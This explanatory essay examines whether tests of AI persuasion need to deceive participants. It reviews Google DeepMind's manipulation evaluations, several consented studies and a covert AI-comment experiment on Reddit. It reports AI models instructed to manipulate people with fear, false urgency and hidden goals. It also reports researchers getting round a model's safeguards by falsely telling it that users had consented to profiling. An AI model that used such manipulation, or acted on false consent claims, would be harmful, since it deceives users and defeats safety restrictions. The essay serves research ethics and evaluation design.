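# Can tests of AI persuasion be valid without deceiving the people who take part?

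## What a persuasion test measures and what participants may not be told

In a persuasion test, people talk with an AI model, usually in a text chat, and researchers measure whether the conversation changes what the participants believe or do. AI developers, government institutes and universities run these tests. Some researchers want to learn what makes a conversation persuasive, while others want to find out whether a model is so persuasive that its developer should restrict it before someone uses it to swing an election or defraud people of their savings.

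People often don't know when they are being manipulated, so some researchers hold that a realistic test must hide something from its participants. How much a researcher may hide depends on the discipline. Experimental economists ban false statements to participants. Psychologists allow them if the researchers debrief participants afterward, telling them what was false or hidden and correcting its effects. AI persuasion tests have features of both fields. Some attach money to participants' choices, as economists do, and most measure opinions on a scale, as psychologists do.

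### Estimates and verdicts

Much of the research on AI persuasion estimates an average effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online survey experiments in which people who had given informed consent talked with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The experiments tested how persuasiveness changes with the scale of the model and with extra training for persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, summarise the main finding: factually rich replies persuaded people more than personal tailoring or a bigger model did. This is useful to know, and no decision about releasing a model depends on whether the true average is a point higher or lower.

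A dangerous-capability evaluation does inform a decision. It tests whether a model can do something harmful well enough to call for safeguards or delay, and it ends in a verdict on whether the model has reached a threshold, the level of a measured capability at which the developer has said it will act. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that this called for stronger safeguards.

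The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a separate threshold for manipulation. The company calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind labels this level exploratory. The definition gives no number, so someone has to judge how large a shift in an experiment counts as substantial.

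An alert threshold gives early warning that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model hits the threshold, the company works with internal and outside experts to assess how close the model is to the level and plans a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the level, the company may move the threshold instead. A model that reaches the level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before its general release. A model that reaches no level counts as acceptable to deploy.

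Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives its verdict on manipulation in one row of a table: the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, showed no significant gain over earlier models, and stayed below the alert threshold. The company still assesses new models for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes a section to the assessment.

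European rules also cover manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models should manage safety and security. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The code is voluntary, and its chairs describe it as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

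OpenAI has been much less willing to test for persuasion before release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its stated reason was that the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that passage in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and calls the argument entirely unpersuasive. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought persuasion might now become a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk category.

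Harmful manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document the company uses to address legal requirements, including the EU code. The framework has three capability tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations before release. This may change again, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

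### What the test measures

Suppose that a participant has $1,000 of pretend money to divide between a steady fund and a risky one. She splits it evenly, talks for ten minutes with an investment chatbot, and then divides it again. The researchers have instructed the chatbot to push the risky fund. (Google DeepMind's study of 2026 included a task much like this.)

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. If a chatbot gets a saver to move $200 into a risky fund, it has persuaded her, whatever it said. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The chatbot engages her reasoning if it explains why someone with thirty years to retirement can take more risk, but bypasses it if it falsely tells her the offer closes tonight. Manipulation does not have to be secret, since a person can notice an appeal to fear and still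 give in to it.

Efficacy is how much a model changes people. For example, participants who talked with the chatbot might put 12 percentage points more of their money into the risky fund than participants who only read about the funds. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, such as false urgency in one reply out of ten. Propensity can rise without a detectable rise in efficacy. When Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told a model to manipulate people about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

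What researchers must hide from participants, if anything, depends on whether they are measuring tactics or efficacy. A researcher can count tactics in a transcript regardless of what the participant believed about the study, and can even generate transcripts with simulated users, although Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones. Measuring efficacy requires real people whose minds could change. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on efficacy because its framework concentrates on harmful outcomes. The dispute over hidden designs is therefore mainly about measuring efficacy.

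A measurement of efficacy can lack internal or external validity. Internal validity is whether a study measures a true effect in its own setting. If participants who talked with the chatbot moved their money only because they had ten extra minutes to think, the chatbot did not cause the effect attributed to it. External validity is whether the effect holds outside the study. People who gamble freely with $1,000 of pretend money may be far more careful with their own savings. Akbulut and colleagues concede a trade-off, since an online study does no real harm but is removed from real life. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in their controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world. Hiding more from participants would not fully close that gap, because it would be unethical to talk them into losing their actual savings.

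### Four things a participant may not know

Deceiving a participant means intentionally giving them false information about the study. Withholding means leaving something out without saying anything false. Researchers can use either to hide any of four facts, and the investment chatbot can illustrate all of them.

| What the participant does not know | Withholding | False statement |
|---|---|---|
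| That a study is going on | A broker adds the chatbot to its ordinary app, and nobody mentions that researchers are recording what customers do. | A customer asks whether this is an experiment, and the help desk says no. |
| That the partner is an AI | The chat window opens without a name or description. | The window introduces the chatbot as Daniel, a human adviser. |
| That the AI is trying to change her mind | The instructions say that she will discuss two funds with a chatbot, and stop there. | The instructions say that the chatbot is neutral. |
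| That the setting or the stakes are invented | The screen offers "Fund A" and "Fund B", and nobody says whether anyone can buy them. | The researchers say that she is testing a new investment platform and that they will invest her bonus. There is no platform and no investment. |

In a covert study, such as one that researchers ran on the forum site Reddit, participants do not know they are being studied, so they cannot consent beforehand. Other kinds of hiding do not rule out prior consent altogether. For example, a participant may have agreed to be in an experiment without knowing that her partner is a machine.

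Recent studies have often withheld whether the persuader was an AI or a human. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers matched each participant with one or the other and did not say which. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants learned only after the experiment that they had been talking with an LLM. Researchers can choose not to hide the AI, though, even when they study persuasion toward conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did not conceal the AI, and its consent form stated that information in the study might not be accurate.

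A study can hide the AI's aim while disclosing everything else. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes conversations in which the AI had an incentive that participants did not know about. The researchers treated this as authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand that something will be false or hidden without knowing what. At the end, they revealed the incentive and their interest in covert influence. Going by their ethics statement, they withheld information about the incentive rather than lying about it. Researchers and ethics boards often use "deception" for both practices, so researchers who report deception may not have told participants anything untrue.

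The two are hardest to tell apart when the setting is invented. A made-up fund needs a description, and a chart of its returns over the past five years is a false statement even without commentary. To avoid saying anything false, researchers could take a real fund, remove its name and dates, and pay participants according to what it actually earned. The usual alternative is a cover story, which gives people who know they are in a study a false account of its purpose or setting. The "new investment platform" in the table is an example.

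### The case for hidden designs

The argument that a persuasion test has to hide something runs through five premises.

1. Real manipulation is hidden. The person or company behind a manipulative chatbot does not announce what the chatbot is for, so the people whose reactions matter are people who do not know.
2. People who know of the manipulation respond differently from people who do not. They might argue back, discount what they hear, or play along.
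3. The difference is large enough to change a verdict. It has to be able to carry a model from one side of a threshold to the other.
4. No consented design can recover the difference. Whatever researchers do with people who have agreed to take part, they cannot find out, or work out from what they do find, how people who know nothing would have responded.
5. The knowledge is worth the cost. The cost falls on the participants, and also on later researchers if people stop believing what they read in consent forms.

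Advertising illustrates the first premise. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 2,012 participants, who chose products using either a search page or an AI agent. When the researchers instructed the AI to promote sponsored products, 61.2 per cent of participants picked one, compared with 22.4 per cent with ordinary search placement and 26.8 per cent with an agent that merely listed the sponsored items first. Participants whom the AI had tried to persuade turned down cash in place of their chosen product as often as other participants did, so they seem to have really wanted what the AI had steered them to. A shop that used such an agent would have an obvious reason not to tell customers about the instruction.

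The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same hidden fact, and it is easy to switch between facts without noticing. The second premise might be true of forewarning (telling people before a message that its purpose is to change their minds) but false of AI disclosure (telling them that they are dealing with an AI). The argument would then support hiding the chatbot's aim, but not pretending that it was a human called Daniel. The fourth premise also depends on what "consented" covers. If it includes authorised deception, the premise is a very strong claim, because participants in such a study may know nothing about the AI's aim. If it covers only studies that tell participants everything, the premise is much easier to defend but does not apply to many designs that people have agreed to.

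The fifth premise is partly about alternatives. If OpenAI is right that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before it, there is less to gain from a test that keeps information from participants. But a developer that intends to decide before release needs a test result sooner than monitoring can provide one.

### Which way the error runs

Participants' knowledge of the study can lower or raise the measured effect. Those who know that the chatbot is meant to sell them the risky fund may resist it, which makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on unsuspecting customers would be. Others may guess that the researchers hope to see a change and adjust their answers to please them, which makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Psychologists use the term "demand effect" for a change in participants' answers caused by their guess at what the researcher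 wants.

Resistance to the chatbot and false reports of persuasion cause different kinds of error. If warned participants really do resist, the study has correctly measured the chatbot's effect on warned people, and the mistake is to apply the result to everyone else, which is a failure of external validity. Internal validity fails too when participants report a change of mind that never happened, because the measurement itself is then wrong. Paying people according to their choices might reduce false reports, since they could lose money by trying to please the researcher, but it gives warned people no reason to resist less.

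Whether either mistake changes the verdict depends on how near the model is to the threshold. Write *e* for the true effect on people who know nothing, *r* for the amount that resistance takes away and *d* for the amount that eagerness adds. The test then measures

*m* = *e* − *r* + *d*.

With a threshold *T*, the test misses a danger when *e* is at or above *T* but *m* falls below it, which happens when *r* − *d* is greater than *e* − *T*. It raises a false alarm when *e* is below *T* but *m* reaches it, which happens when *d* − *r* is at least *T* − *e*. In an invented example, the threshold is a shift of 10 percentage points into the risky fund. A chatbot with a true effect of 12 points passes as safe if resistance lowers the measured effect by 4. A chatbot with a true effect of 7 points causes a false alarm if eager participants raise the measured effect by 5. If the true effect is 30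 points, lowering the measurement by 4 doesn't change the verdict, though the error would matter more to a scientist who wanted the average effect than to the safety team.

Comparing two models removes part of the problem. If a warning cuts every model's effect by a third, the more persuasive model still comes out ahead, and a finding of "no significant gain over earlier models" could still hold. A test against a fixed threshold remains vulnerable, because the warning may keep a model below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed.

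A missed danger also has worse consequences than a false alarm. Under Google DeepMind's procedure, a false alarm at the alert threshold leads to a closer look, in which experts may find that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This takes time and may lead to some unnecessary safeguards. A missed danger gets no such review, because a model below the threshold already counts as acceptable.

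Developers try to allow for this with a safety margin. Google DeepMind includes one when it decides whether a model has reached a level, and it applies safeguards if the evidence cannot rule out that the model has. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, but it has no manipulation tiers and so no threshold to which it could apply this. A margin can make up for resistance in a persuasion test only if it is at least as wide as the effect that resistance removes. To set the margin, a developer needs to estimate *r*, most directly by comparing people who received a warning with people who did not.

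## What participants were told in existing AI persuasion studies

The finding that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below Google DeepMind's alert threshold for manipulation came from experiments with people. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the protocol and fuller results, with appendices that reproduce the policies, funds, supplements and petitions shown to participants. Their paper is a good source on what a developer tells participants in such a test and what the developer makes up.

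### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms, which pay people for short online tasks. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy. About a third then read arguments on flip cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one AI condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as talking the person into the riskier fund, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again and were asked both for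 a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser, and for money.

The flip cards were one-sided too. If the researchers had picked the risky fund for a participant, she saw three points in its favour and three against the steady one. The study therefore compares a chatbot with cards that were also designed to persuade, so a model could persuade many people and still do no better than the cards.

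The table gives two outcomes for each subject, as percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out against the side the cards or the AI promoted.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated to a group on the promoted side | 12% | 15% | 15% |
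| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their final strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best in finance, where it beat the cards on both beliefs and money. In policy, it changed more minds than the cards and more participants signed a petition (about 40 per cent against 34 per cent), but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, it changed significantly more minds than the cards only when the researchers told it to manipulate. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

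In finance, participants staked the bonus on whatever allocation they had chosen, so the higher rate shows that more people were willing to back their choice after a chat, but not that the model had moved their money into the fund it was promoting.

Manipulative tactics were only weakly linked to success. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where telling the model to manipulate made them far more common but did not significantly increase persuasion. People were less likely to change their beliefs when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when they contained attacks on an out-group or doubts about the media and other sources. No tactic was correlated with a change in behaviour. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

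The tactic counts are also rough because an LLM did the counting. It matched expert labels on 95 per cent of a set of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

### The fictions in the Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues invented much of the world around these conversations.

- In the policy studies, they led participants to believe that local civic non-profits were partners in the research. They had made up the non-profits, with names such as Citizens for Public Media and Transit Forward.
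- They invited participants to donate part or all of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the US) to one of these non-profits, which could not receive it.
- In the finance studies, they said that they had recruited participants to beta test an AI investment platform, meaning to try it out before its launch.
- The two funds on this platform were fictitious, though the researchers modelled them on real ones.
- They gave participants a further $1 or £1 (less in India) to keep or invest, and said that a "Historical Market Replay" would double it, return it or halve it. Participants took a quiz on the possible pay-outs. No replay ever ran.
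- In the health studies, the cover story was a beta test of an AI health platform, and participants chose between two fictitious supplements. The description of one claimed that it had reduced inflammation by over 95 per cent within two hours in trials.
- Participants could give up bonus money for credit towards a trial supply of the supplement, which no shop could have sold them.
- The flip cards had invented origins. The researchers presented them as summaries of top Google Search results in policy, analysts' opinions in finance and focus-group reviews in health.

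The researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window during the study, because anyone who searched for Transit Forward would have found nothing and might have doubted the story about the non-profits. This rule also made it harder to check the chatbot's claims, as a cautious person at home might do, so the model probably looked more persuasive in the study than it would be at home.

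The invented focus-group reviews may have affected the results more directly. The cards worked much better in health than in the other subjects. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted option, 58 per cent of those who read the health cards moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, compared with 17 per cent in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to participants more than analysts' views or search summaries did. If so, the model did poorly against the cards in health partly because the invented reviews made the cards more persuasive.

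Participants knew they were talking to an AI, because both cover stories mentioned an AI platform and the closing questionnaire called the partner "the AI chatbot". They did not know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In the questionnaire, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In finance the average was 3.8 in both AI conditions, so people leaned towards trusting a chatbot with a covert goal. In health, where the chatbot was less persuasive, the average was 3 or lower. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable. Clumsy persuasion would explain both the distrust and the smaller effect, so these results do not establish that persuasion works where the aim stays hidden.

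At the end, participants watched a debriefing video, read a text and took a compulsory quiz. The debriefing disclosed, among other things, that no investment had taken place. The quiz can test whether people understood the correction, but not whether the debriefing undid the effects of the conversation.

The appendices don't include the consent form, so a reader can't tell whether participants agreed beforehand that some of what they read might be false. If they did, this was authorised deception. If they didn't, they consented only to what they had been falsely told was a product test. Akbulut and colleagues also don't say whether they paid every bonus in full. A participant who "donated" 40 per cent of her bonus expected to keep the other 60. If she later received the full bonus, the false statement cost her nothing. If she received only 60 per cent, she lost money to a donation that nobody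 received. King announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies, which should include the wording of the consent form.

### Studies with fewer inventions

Other researchers have hidden an AI's aim with less elaborate setups. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the US and UK talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. In the consent form, the researchers told them that they would talk with an AI about a fictional scenario and that some content might involve "mild persuasive language". The researchers added that they would not describe all the details until the end, to keep the results valid.

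The withheld detail was the model's incentive. In the harmful versions, the model steered participants towards choices such as spending more money or relying on the AI for emotional support. In the "prosocial" versions, it steered them towards cheaper options or relying on other people. Beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the harmful incentives but did not measurably move towards the prosocial ones, perhaps because many participants already agreed with the prosocial position. Giving the model personal information about the participant made no significant difference. The study shows that researchers can tell participants that they are withholding something and still record a shift. Every participant read this disclosure in the consent form, so the study cannot show whether the shift would have been larger without it.

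Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in situations such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In one version of the study, GPT-4o tried to help. In a second, it had a hidden instruction to steer the person to a particular harmful option. In a third, it had both the hidden instruction and a list of established manipulation strategies. The researchers described the study to participants as research on personalised AI-assisted decision-making. This description was incomplete but accurate, since the AI did assist with decisions and had the participant's personality scores.

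In the emotional scenarios, 42 per cent of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a chat with the manipulative AI, compared with 13 per cent after a chat with the neutral one. The list of strategies added little to this effect. The gap was also large in the financial scenarios, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. They are 62.3 per cent against 35.8 in the abstract, and 61.4 against 28.3 in the results section.

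Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the AI had an ulterior motive, but in the financial scenarios 13 per cent of those who had talked with the manipulative AI mentioned signs of one anyway. The figure rose to 29 per cent when the AI had the list of strategies. Researchers who hide an aim can't assume that every participant is unaware of it, and if they never ask about suspicions, their results will average participants who had them with those who didn't.

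Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used real elections rather than an invented setting. In the US experiment, participants had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Those who talked with the pro-Harris AI were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. Corresponding effects in Canada and Poland ranged from 6 to 10 points. When researchers in the Canadian experiment instructed the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell by about 7 points.

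Before the conversation, Lin and colleagues told the US participants that its purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". In the debriefing, they revealed that they had explicitly instructed the AI to persuade. The stated purpose was vague but defensible, whereas the claim that the AI was neutral was false.

Nature Asia (2025) reported the opposite in its summary of the research, that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Lin and colleagues' supplement lists what they told participants, so it is more reliable, at least for the US experiment. The Canadian procedure was similar, and the changes they list do not concern these instructions. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert made the weaker claim that participants knew they were in an experiment. The researchers had told the US participants that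 they had nothing to guard against, so a reader who trusts Nature Asia's summary would mistake the results for effects on people who had been warned, and might expect larger effects on people who had not.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also used real political issues. It covers 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations with leading models of early 2025 shifted opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a static message by the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Focusing on facts made models more persuasive, but it also made the claims of the most persuasive models less accurate.

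### Where consent stops

| Study | That it is a study | That the partner is an AI | The AI's aim | Setting and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Known | Known, at least in finance and health | Hidden | False: partners, platforms, products, donation and investment |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Known | Known | Withheld, with notice that details were missing | Openly fictional scenario |
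| Sabour and colleagues | Known | Known | Withheld | Openly hypothetical |
| Lin and colleagues (US) | Known | Known | False: "neutral" | Real election |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Known | Not stated with the main results | Not stated with the main results | Real political issues |

Everyone in these five studies knew they were taking part in research. Researchers also have little reason to hide whether the partner is an AI or a human, unless they want to compare the two as persuaders. In the four studies whose instructions are clear, participants agreed to talk with a chatbot without knowing that it would take a side.

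The researchers went from withholding information to deceiving participants at different points. Lin and colleagues did so with one word describing the AI. Akbulut and colleagues did so mainly with the setting, but their cover story also affects what people believe about the AI's aim. Someone who thinks she is trying out an investment platform will naturally assume that its assistant is there to serve customers, even if nobody tells her so.

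The table leaves out false statements by the AI itself. In one arm of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasiveness did not increase. Deceiving a participant usually means misleading her about the study, so a fabricated statistic about immigration doesn't count. She still leaves with a false belief, because of a claim the researchers arranged for her to hear. A consent form can deal with this by warning that the AI may say untrue things, as one did in the study of conspiracy theories mentioned earlier, and the warning doesn't reveal which side the AI will argue.

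The five studies show that AI can persuade people who have agreed to be in an experiment. None of them compared people who knew the AI's aim with people who did not, so they can't show how much of the effect depended on what the researchers hid.

### Why simulated users are not enough

Tests of AI persuasion can avoid deceiving people by using no human participants. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its replies, and a simulated user is a second model that plays the human side of the conversation. Both are inexpensive and allow tests that would be unacceptable with real people. But neither can measure efficacy, because neither involves a person whose mind could change.

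Akbulut and colleagues ran simulations with four user personas, which had high or low expertise and high or low resistance. In the prompt for the least resistant persona, they told the simulated user that it tended to accept the AI's advice. If the researchers had asked this persona whether it was persuaded, its answer would largely have reflected that prompt.

Akbulut and colleagues used the simulations only to count manipulative tactics. These appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the researchers told the model to manipulate and in 22.3 per cent when they gave it only a goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. With both groups, though, the model used these tactics more often when told to manipulate, so simulations may still be useful for comparing prompts or models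 by how often they try to manipulate.

A more promising idea is to let people have the conversations once, then train or prompt a model to predict how such conversations change minds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tests this. The researchers applied existing automated measures of manipulation and persuasion to their 1,035 conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of people's belief shifts, and the correlation was weak (0.14). They also asked four models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final belief. The best model reached a correlation of 0.46 with the actual change, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

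Errors in the predicted average matter more for a safety verdict than the correlation does. The actual mean change was 3.3 points, but GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and a Llama model from Meta predicted 6.1. A developer that relied on such predictions could place the same chatbot well below a threshold or well above it, depending on which model made them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides better evidence for prediction. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict belief change, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive with real people, so the predictions were clearly informative. But they depended on those earlier human conversations, and a predictor trained on one generation of models could miss a new way of persuading.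 Checking for this would take another trial with people.

### Which fictions the measurement needs

There is a stronger case for hiding the AI's aim from participants than for hiding anything else, because real manipulators hide theirs. But researchers can hide it without lying, by not mentioning it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* took this approach, and Sabour and colleagues found large effects after giving participants a true but incomplete description of their study. A beta-test cover story isn't obviously better than telling participants that they will make some financial decisions with an AI's help.

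Invented products prevent loyalty to a real brand from getting mixed up with the effect of the conversation, and Sabour and colleagues left their products unnamed for this reason. In health studies, invented products also prevent a manipulative chatbot from pushing people towards a real pill with real side effects. Neither reason requires researchers to tell participants that the product exists. They do so to make the choice feel consequential, which openly hypothetical choices can't do to the same degree. This is a real advantage for measuring behaviour, and the supplement trial probably couldn't keep it without the lie.

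The investment could have been real if Akbulut and colleagues had paid out the past returns of real, unnamed funds, as suggested earlier. Each participant could gain at most an extra dollar or pound by investing, so even if all 3,309 participants in the finance studies had earned the maximum, the additional cost would have been at most a few thousand dollars. Using a fictional investment saved the researchers that small amount of money and the work of building a replay of past returns.

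Making the donations would have been even cheaper, because the money was to come out of bonuses that the researchers had already promised. An honest version would be inconvenient because it needs real organisations on both sides of nine policies, and a technology company may not want to send money to campaigns for and against police facial recognition. Real organisations also have reputations, so a participant might support the policy but dislike the group. This is a fair objection about measurement, but the researchers could reduce the problem by offering several groups on each side. With real organisations, they would no longer need to keep people in the browser window to protect the cover story.

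The invented sources on the flip cards are the hardest to defend. A card could present an argument without attributing it to an analyst or a focus group. The attributions were there to make the cards plausible, but in health they may have distorted the comparison that the study depends on.

Lin and colleagues' false statement would have been the easiest to remove, because they only had to delete the word "neutral". Realism is a weak reason to keep the word, since the claim came from the researchers, whom participants had more reason to trust than a campaign's chatbot. A dishonest campaign would also call its chatbot neutral, but the chatbot would make that claim itself, and people could decide whether to believe it.

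## A covert field experiment on Reddit

Everyone in the five studies above knew they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were being studied. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost 4 million members, and counted how often a comment changed someone's view. The researchers have stayed anonymous. They described the experiment in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, while it was still running.

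The researchers worked covertly because earlier studies took place in artificial settings and often relied on paid crowdworkers. Crowdworkers know that researchers are observing them, so they may behave differently from people who argue on a forum in their spare time. The experiment is therefore a good case for examining whether hiding a study makes its results more valid.

### How the experiment worked

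On r/ChangeMyView, someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a public mark called a delta. The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. Their system handled each new post in six steps.

1. A model discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned.
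3. In the personalised condition, a model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.
4. The system generated 16 draft replies. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the guessed profile. In the community-aligned condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.
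5. Another model picked the best draft in a knockout tournament.
6. An account that passed as a person posted the winner after a random delay, typically of around 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed the comments for harmful content, but the accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The researchers gave the models a false account of the study too. In the profiling prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they wrote that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, describe this as a way to bypass the models' safety restrictions. If that is right, the researchers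 expected a model to refuse to profile people who had not consented, so they claimed consent they had never sought.

### The results

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI's success rate put it in the 99th percentile. The researchers wrote that this came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. But the percentile only ranks the AI against people on a debating forum. It doesn't show how far anyone's belief moved or whether harm would follow, and a safety verdict depends on both.

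The comparisons among the three AI conditions are the most reliable because the researchers assigned those conditions at random. Personalisation made almost no difference, although the intervals do not rule out a modest benefit. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, whose participants had consented, also found no significant effect of giving a model personal information. The covert and consented studies therefore reached much the same conclusion on the question the Reddit experiment was best designed to answer.

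### The comparison with humans

The AI's advantage over people is much less certain, because the researchers did not assign any posts to human writers. Their baseline is the share of ordinary users' direct replies that led to a delta at some point in the exchange that followed. Many of those users probably wrote a line or two and moved on. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found a median length of 226 words. Each comment had also been chosen over 15 other drafts. A person who put that much work into every reply would probably also do better than 3 per cent.

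The researchers addressed part of this problem by allowing for how quickly each comment appeared, and the AI's advantage remained. The generic AI also did better than about 96 per cent of "experts", active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. It was probably a strong persuader by the forum's standards, but the size of its lead is unclear because experts choose which posts to answer. The AI also skipped posts about recent events, and the researchers don't say whether they left such posts out of the human figures.

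The covert design did not cause this fault. The researchers could have secretly had people write replies to a random share of the posts. A study with consent can also randomise its human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did so, and included a third group whose AI discussed a neutral topic.

The success rates also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum. If annoyed posters were more likely to delete their posts, those who remained were unusually open to persuasion.

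By a rough calculation, the missing posts could more than halve the measured success rate. If the three conditions were about equal in size, some 70 of the 478 comments won a delta, or about 15 per cent. If none of the 583 missing posts won one, the rate falls below 7 per cent. That is still more than twice the human baseline, so deletions can't explain the whole gap, but a threshold could easily fall between 7 and 15 per cent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar overall rate of about 8 per cent.

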